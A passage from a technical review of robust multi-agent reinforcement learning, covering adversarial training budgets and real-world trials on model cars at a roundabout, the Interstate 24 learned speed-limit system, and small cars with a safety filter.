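The penalty improved both scores. The learned adversary lowered the clean score by a fifth when the policy had no memory, but not when it had memory. The earlier adversarial method made both scores worse. Many of these averages have standard deviations of several hundred points, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance. Still, the table doesn't show that robustness lowers the clean score by a fixed amount.

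Preparing for errors might help a team learn for at least two reasons. Disturbed observations expose the agents to more varied situations, and a penalty on sharp changes narrows the search to simpler policies. The contamination version of DrIGM may also benefit from a lower discount factor, which makes the algorithm rely less on its own uncertain estimates of the distant future and can make learning steadier. If that is the cause, ordinary training with a better discount factor would produce the same improvement.

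A higher score on exact information after robust training benefits whoever uses the policy, but it doesn't refute the trade-off. If a team already plays the best policy for exact information, robust training can only lower that score or leave it unchanged. In the two-state game, the policy that is safe against any reading earns 50 where the ordinary one earns 100, and no better learning algorithm can change that.

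### Computing time and the wrong budget

Robust training takes more computation, but usually only before deployment. In ERNIE, each of the K steps in the search for the worst error needs a forward and a backward pass through the policy network. With K = 10, the penalty alone takes roughly ten times as much computation as an ordinary policy update, although total training time rises by much less if the simulator is the slow part. The Stackelberg term adds two more backward passes. The finished policy runs as fast as an ordinary one of the same size, but it may have to be larger. In ERNIE's traffic tests, networks with 32 or 64 units lost much more performance under strong disturbances than those with 128 or 256.

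RMA3C needs an additional network for every agent. Its computing needs are hard to judge because Han and colleagues report 100,000 training episodes in the text but 10,000 in their list of settings.

Finding the right budget ρ can take more compute than any of the above. A designer who tries five values of ρ and trains five teams for each needs 25 training runs.

A budget that is too small leaves the team unprepared, but one that is too large can make its policy useless. The StarCraft test shows the second problem, and the discount factor formula suggests why it happens. Rewards count for roughly 1/(1 − γ(1 − ρ)) steps ahead. With γ = 0.99, that is 100 steps when ρ is 0, about 50 when ρ is 0.01, 9 when it is 0.1 and 3 when it is 0.3. The paper attributes the falling gains to excessive caution, which in this version of the method means that rewards more than a few steps away, including the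 reward for winning the battle, barely affect the soldiers' actions.

He et al. found a similar pattern when they trained RMAAC with different budgets. Results were close for all budgets up to 0.1 and worst at 2. However, these scores come from training, while the adversaries were still active, and a stronger adversary lowers any policy's score. They don't measure how much training with a large budget lowers the performance of a team whose sensors turn out to be good.

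The value-factorization paper chose ρ by training in one climate and testing in two others, a sensible method if such data exist. For wrong state information, the equivalent would be recordings of the errors that several real agents make at the same time. Without them, a designer can only tune the budget against simulated errors, and the policy may end up robust to simulated sensor errors but not to real ones.

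## What has happened when multi-agent policies left the simulator?

Robust training is useful only if its benefit carries over to real machines. To check this, researchers can train two policies that differ only in whether their training included errors, then run both on the same vehicles with the same sensors. Two early experiments with model cars did roughly that. Learned policies have since been tested in much harder conditions on a busy motorway, but without a robustly trained policy for comparison.

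### Model cars at a roundabout

The University of Delaware has a 1:25 scale model city with small self-driving cars. In *Simulation to Scaled City*, Jang, Remer and colleagues (2018) sent two platoons into one of its roundabouts, three cars from the north and four from the west. A learned policy controlled the speed of the first car in each platoon, and the other cars followed a standard formula that imitates human drivers.

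If both platoons arrive at once, they get in each other's way. In the simulator, the policy learned to slow the western platoon so that the northern one could go first. Jang and colleagues trained one version with exact data and another with Gaussian noise in both observations and actions. The noise slowed learning, but both versions ended with almost the same reward, so the simulator's scores did not show that one would do better on physical cars.

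In the model city, without further training, the two versions behaved very differently:

| Control of the leading cars | Average travel time | Longest travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Standard formula | 15.71 s | 23.99 s |
| Policy trained without noise | 15.68 s | 20.62 s |
| Policy trained with noise | 14.81 s | 18.68 s |

The policy trained with noise cut the average time by nearly 6% (the paper rounds this down to 5%) and the longest time by 22%. The policy trained without noise left the average almost unchanged. Its cars also collided, sometimes causing pile-ups, and the policy often mistimed the western platoon, so northern cars cut the platoon in two.

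The times come from only three trials with the learned policies and one with the standard formula. The cars always started from the same places, so the trials don't show how either policy would handle different traffic. The collisions are stronger evidence than the 0.9-second difference, because the policy trained with noise had none.

But inaccurate sensors probably didn't cause those collisions, because overhead cameras tracked every car to within a millimetre. In the simulator, whose roads are apparently full size, the noise added to the leading cars' positions during training had a standard deviation of 44.3 metres. That corresponds to about 1.8 metres in the model city, more than a thousand times the tracking error. The simulator also left out friction and the delay before a car responds to a command, and a policy trained with noise may simply be more cautious about all such differences.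 Jang and colleagues acknowledge that they never tested the observation noise and the action noise separately, so the action noise alone might have been enough.

The experiment also avoided much of what makes teams fragile, because one network received the data for both leading cars and chose both accelerations. The two cars could therefore never act on conflicting information.

### Random noise against an adversary

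Chalaki, Beaver and colleagues (2019), in *Zero-Shot Autonomous Vehicle Policy Transfer*, returned to the same roundabout and separated the two kinds of error. They also varied the size of the platoons, released them at slightly random times and ran many more trials. They trained seven policies, three with Gaussian noise, three against a learned adversary and one with no errors:

| Errors in training | Trials | Average time | Time saved | Crashes |
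|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard formula, no learning | 47 | 23.6 s | | 0 |
| None | 32 | 22.8 s | 3.5% | 0 |
| Random, observations | 18 | 23.0 s | 2.6% | 0 |
| Random, actions | 37 | 23.1 s | 2.4% | 0 |
| Random, both | 26 | 25.8 s | −9.2% | 0 |
| Adversarial, observations | 26 | 21.4 s | 9.6% | 10 |
| Adversarial, actions | 23 | 22.1 s | 6.4% | 0 |
| Adversarial, both | 29 | 22.1 s | 6.3% | 0 |

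Chalaki and colleagues conclude that adversarial training transfers to physical cars considerably better than training with Gaussian noise. The results are much less encouraging for errors in state information. The policy trained with random errors in its observations saved slightly less time than the ordinary policy, which was trained without errors. The policy trained with adversarial errors in its observations was the fastest, but its two leading cars accelerated hard and crashed into each other. It had ten crashes in 26 trials, so an engineer would surely prefer the ordinary policy.

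The policy trained against an adversary that disturbed both observations and actions was fast and did not crash, but a policy trained against an adversary that disturbed only actions did just as well. Training with false observations therefore had no detectable benefit in these trials.

The comparison between random and adversarial errors isn't quite fair either, because the random errors in the actions had a standard deviation of 0.5, while the adversary could change an action by at most 0.1. Such large random errors may explain why the policy trained with both kinds of random noise held the western platoon back far too long. Each row also comes from a single trained policy, so luck in training could account for some of the gaps.

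Zero crashes in 29 trials is also weaker evidence than it looks. A policy with a true crash rate of 10% would still complete 29 independent trials without a crash about 5% of the time.

The most surprising result is that the policy trained without errors never crashed, although its predecessor in the earlier experiment did. Besides changing the noise, Chalaki and colleagues had switched to a different learning algorithm, penalized jerky driving and speeding, allowed the cars to brake three times as hard, and lowered the top speed in the simulator from 15 to 8 metres per second. Any of these changes could have prevented the collisions that noise seemed to prevent in 2018.

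### Speed limits on Interstate 24

Since March 8, 2024, a learned policy has chosen the speed limits along 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. The interstate carries more than 160,000 vehicles a day there and has stop-and-go traffic every morning. The limits appear on 67 gantries, which are frames over the road with electronic signs. Each gantry is one agent, and its limit can change every 30 seconds. Lower limits warn drivers of slow traffic ahead.

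Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment*, describe how the system works:

1. Sixty radar units beside the road measure the speed of the traffic and its occupancy, the share of time that a vehicle is in front of the sensor. The system averages these measurements over 90 seconds to reduce noise and interpolates missing values.
2. The gantry furthest down the road chooses first, and the others follow in order. Each receives the speed and occupancy at its own sensor and at that of the next gantry upstream, and the limit that its downstream neighbour has chosen.
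3. The policy picks a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 miles per hour. A mask removes any limit more than 10 above the one downstream, so drivers never meet a sudden drop from 70 to 50.
4. Three rule-based guards check the result and correct it if necessary.

In *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use the same network for all gantries. It was trained with MAPPO in a simulator with eight gantries on seven miles of road, assuming that only 5% of drivers obey the signs. They mention neither sensor noise nor an adversary in their account of the training, although they leave the full settings to an earlier paper. They found measurable differences between observations on the road and those in the simulator, but still deployed the policy on the motorway without retraining it on real traffic.

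#### What the guards correct

The first guard keeps the limits close to the actual speed of the traffic. If the policy picks 30 while cars are moving at 43 miles per hour, the guard rounds 43 up and posts 50, or 40 if the next gantry downstream shows 30. It makes a similar correction if the policy picks 70 on a crowded road. The second guard applies the legal maximum on stretches where that is below 70. The third smooths out isolated peaks. If three gantries in a row would show 30, 60 and 50, it changes the 60 to 50.

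None of these guards checks whether the radar is right. If a faulty unit reports 25 miles per hour on a clear road and the policy picks 30, the first guard compares the 30 with the same false reading and leaves it unchanged. The mask then limits the next three gantries upstream to at most 40, 50 and 60, so one bad sensor lowers the limits at four gantries, spaced about half a mile apart.

The guards can also fail to correct the error when the radar misses a queue. If the radar reports 65 in nearly stationary traffic and the policy picks 70, the guard rounds 65 up to 70 and leaves the policy's choice unchanged. Neighbouring sensors may still detect the queue, but the guards don't compare readings between sensors.

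#### Why 98.4% is not a measure of robustness

From March to September 2024, the system made about 34 million decisions. Zhang and colleagues report that, excluding gantries with special speed limits, the system used the policy's choice without correction in 98.4% of westbound decisions and 97.6% of eastbound ones. At peak hours, these shares fell to 93.0% westbound and 86.5% eastbound, mostly because the first guard intervened more often.

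The whole-day figures include nights, when the road is nearly empty and 70 is almost always correct. In these figures, a choice also counts as the policy's own even if the mask had already removed the options that would have broken the rule on sudden drops.

More importantly, a useless policy that chose 50 at every gantry, whatever the traffic, would score higher. It would reach 100% even with every radar unit switched off, because the mask would never remove that choice, the first guard only checks choices of 30 and 70, and a row of identical limits has no isolated peaks. The count shows that the learned policy follows the road authority's rules well, which mattered for getting permission to use it. It doesn't show whether the signs help drivers or how the policy handles bad readings.

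### What better data would have changed

A separate network of 276 cameras films about four miles of the same road, in enough detail to track individual vehicles. Zhang and colleagues used it to check the warnings on 15 weekday mornings in June 2024. They simulated cars moving at the recorded speeds. If a car dropped below 30 miles per hour between two gantries, the first gantry should have shown 30 when the car passed it. A warning was false if the car never slowed below 40.

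| Algorithm | Input | Source of the true speeds | Slowdowns with a correct warning | False warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | Radar | Radar | 98.0% | 8.0% |
| Learned policy | Radar | Cameras | 88.6% | 1.6% |
| Older rule-based algorithm | Radar | Cameras | 74.4% | 1.7% |
| Learned policy | Cameras, average of all lanes | Cameras | 94.0% | 0.8% |
| Learned policy | Cameras, each lane separately | Cameras | 96.1% | 1.6% |

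An engineer with only the radar data would have thought the policy missed 2% of slowdowns, when it missed 11.4%. The radar averages out short slowdowns, so they don't appear in the policy's input or in any evaluation that uses the same data. A robustness test needs a second, better source of information about the true state.

The table also gives a rare estimate of how much imperfect state information worsens a team's performance in daily use. Camera data averaged over all lanes cut missed slowdowns from 11.4% to 6.0% without any change to the policy. The radar's main weakness here is probably smoothing and delay rather than noise. A 90-second average describes traffic as it was about 45 seconds earlier. If the end of a queue moves back towards approaching drivers at 12 miles per hour, it travels 0.15 miles in that time, half the typical distance between radar units.

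These results favour better information over robust training, at least as a first step. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a component that estimates the detailed traffic pattern from the radar data. This would be cheaper than lining the whole road with cameras and wouldn't require retraining the policy. They didn't test whether a policy trained with smoothed and delayed readings could close part of the gap by warning drivers earlier.

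Only the learned policy with radar input controlled the signs on those mornings. For the other combinations, Zhang and colleagues computed what the signs would have shown in the same traffic. Different displays might have changed the traffic, though probably not by much if few drivers obey the signs.

The learned policy also reacted faster to unexpected jams, lowering the limits less than a minute after a jam began, on average, compared with 2.15 minutes for the older algorithm. But Zhang and colleagues took the starting times of the jams from the radar data, so neither figure includes any delay in the radar itself.

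### Did the signs make the road safer?

Crashes matter more to drivers than warning rates do, but the policy's effect on crashes is much harder to isolate. Zhang and colleagues compared the year before the signs went live in June 2023 with the year after. At places and times where the signs showed a reduced limit, or would have in the earlier year, crashes fell by 14%, from 18.4 to 15.8 a month. Everywhere else they rose by 12%, from 23.6 to 26.5. The paper's headline reduction of 26% appears to be the sum of these two percentages. Total crashes barely changed, from 42.0 to 42.3 a month, while traffic grew by 6.6%.

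The learned policy controlled the signs for less than a third of that second year. The older algorithm ran them until March 2024, so the crash figures mostly reflect the older algorithm's performance.

Later evaluations cover longer periods. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) summarizes Tennessee's final report, which uses data up to December 2024. The report compared each phase of the project with earlier years, including the months from March 2024 in which the learned policy set the limits. However, the summary gives crash figures only for all phases together. Primary crashes fell by 7%, from 1,811 to 1,679 a year, and average travel times hardly changed although traffic grew by 8%. The lower figure is about 140 crashes a month, more than three times as many as Zhang and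 colleagues counted, probably because they included only crashes that caused a visible jam in the radar data.

*Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies* (Gu and Han, 2025), a University of Tennessee evaluation, is less positive. Gu and Han found that secondary crashes, those that follow from an earlier crash, fell by 13.8%, compared with the 50% that Zhang and colleagues had reported. They also found that peak-hour congestion now starts 20 to 30 minutes earlier and lasts 30 to 60 minutes longer, and they suspect the system's cautious settings are the cause. According to the department's summary of their work, *Signal System Upgrades at Intersections on Tennessee's I-24 Smart Corridor* (2026), the average westbound trip rose from 26 to 32.5 minutes after the signs were installed and stayed there. Westbound traffic grew by 10.3% over the same period, which could explain much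 of the increase.

The two evaluations also disagree about the benefit per dollar spent, which Tennessee's report estimates at $4.98 and Gu and Han estimate at $1.13. Tennessee's figure assumes a service life of 15 years and a discount rate of 3.1%, while Gu and Han assume 10 years and 7%, and their estimate covers the whole corridor project.

Gu and Han found the old radar records too limited to describe traffic before the signs went live, so they bought speed data from another source. For the crash comparison, Zhang and colleagues relied on radar records from that year to decide when the signs would have shown a reduced limit. If those records missed some slow traffic, crashes in that traffic ended up in the wrong group.

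The I-24 speed control system was still running when Zhang and colleagues published their assessment in March 2025. It had made 70 million decisions by its first anniversary, according to CPS-VO's *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24*. So a multi-agent policy trained in a simulator can work with imperfect sensors on a real road for at least a year, though how much this one improves traffic is still in dispute.

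### Small cars with a safety filter

The small cars built by Smith and colleagues come closer to a team whose members act on their own information. Each car uses its own laser scanner, camera and motion sensors, and broadcasts its position, speed and intended action ten times a second. Smith and colleagues trained the policy with delayed information from the other cars and with an extra network that estimates the worst future outcome of each action. On the real cars, they delayed messages by up to 0.3 seconds.

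They drove the cars on a three-lane road and a two-lane oval, with up to two obstacles. They then repeated the trials without the safety filter, which overrides actions that would bring a car too close to the one ahead, and again without radio:

| Version | Collisions with 0, 1 and 2 obstacles (both tracks) | Time on the three-lane road | Time on the oval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 0, 0, 0 | 34.2–36.1 s | 47.6–49.7 s |
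| No safety filter | 1, 2, 3 | 31.8–33.0 s | 41.3–43.1 s |
| No radio | 0, 1, 1 | 36.7–38.5 s | 54.8–57.1 s |

The filter prevented every collision, but trips took about 8 to 15% longer with it. Radio made the trips faster and reduced the share of steps in which the filter intervened from 18.7% to 11.4%. The collision counts are very small, though, and Smith and colleagues don't report how many runs they made in each setting.

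Most interventions happened when a car's information was out of date or wrong. Typical cases were a fast approach while messages were late, a car ahead that had braked before its latest message arrived, and a misjudged lane. So the filter was doing much of what robust training is supposed to do.

All the versions tested on the real cars used the robustly trained policy, so these trials can't show what the training contributed. Smith and colleagues compared it with an ordinary policy in the simulator, with the filter switched off. The ordinary policy had 45 collisions in 50 episodes and the robust one had 42, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The complete system, with the filter on, had none. But another version with the filter, listed as having no message delay, had 28, so the filter alone didn't guarantee safety in the simulator.

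Another simulator result is harder to interpret. Smith and colleagues added random noise to all the vehicles' observations and removed the "structured components" of their system, and the policy had only 10 collisions in 50 episodes. If this version had no filter, it's strange that noise made it so much safer than the 42-collision version. Perhaps they also trained the policy with noise, which would make this result the paper's best evidence for noise injection, but they only mention noise during the test.

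### Training, guards or design?

Among these systems, safety filters have the clearest evidence, because Smith and colleagues ran the same policy with and without one. But an effective filter makes it harder to judge the training. If the filter prevents every collision, neither a robust policy nor an ordinary one will have any. The number of times the filter intervenes could still distinguish them. If the ordinary policy needed the filter in 25% of steps and the robust one in only 14%, the training would have made the team less dependent on a filter that can itself receive a wrong position.

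On Interstate 24, careful design probably deserves more of the credit than robust training. The policy can choose only five speed limits, so a small error in the measured speed often doesn't change the sign. A wrong choice can be corrected after 30 seconds if the next reading is better. Before a new version controls any signs, the engineers run it on live data for about a month and watch what it would do. This exposes the policy to the real sensors' errors, including ones nobody thought to simulate.

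The model cars provide more direct support for robust training, but the two experiments had different results. In 2018, training with noise produced a good policy, while training without it produced a dangerous one. A year later, with softer driving rules and stronger brakes in the simulator, the policy trained without noise was safe and slightly faster than the ones trained with it. Noise injection may be useful mainly when the rest of the design is poor, but a single training run per method isn't enough to tell. Neither experiment had inaccurate sensors.

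All these trials also took place on roads, where a car can usually slow down or stop when its information is uncertain. A drone needs a fairly good estimate of its own motion just to stay in place, so a filter that commands a stop offers it less protection.

Interstate 24 would be a good place to run the missing comparison. On the four miles with cameras, researchers can measure the errors of several neighbouring radar units at the same time, data that designers of robust teams usually lack. They could train one policy with those recorded errors and another without them, run both on live data without letting them control the signs, and count the slowdowns each one misses. Zhang and colleagues have published the policy's code, and they already used this method to compare it with the older algorithm.
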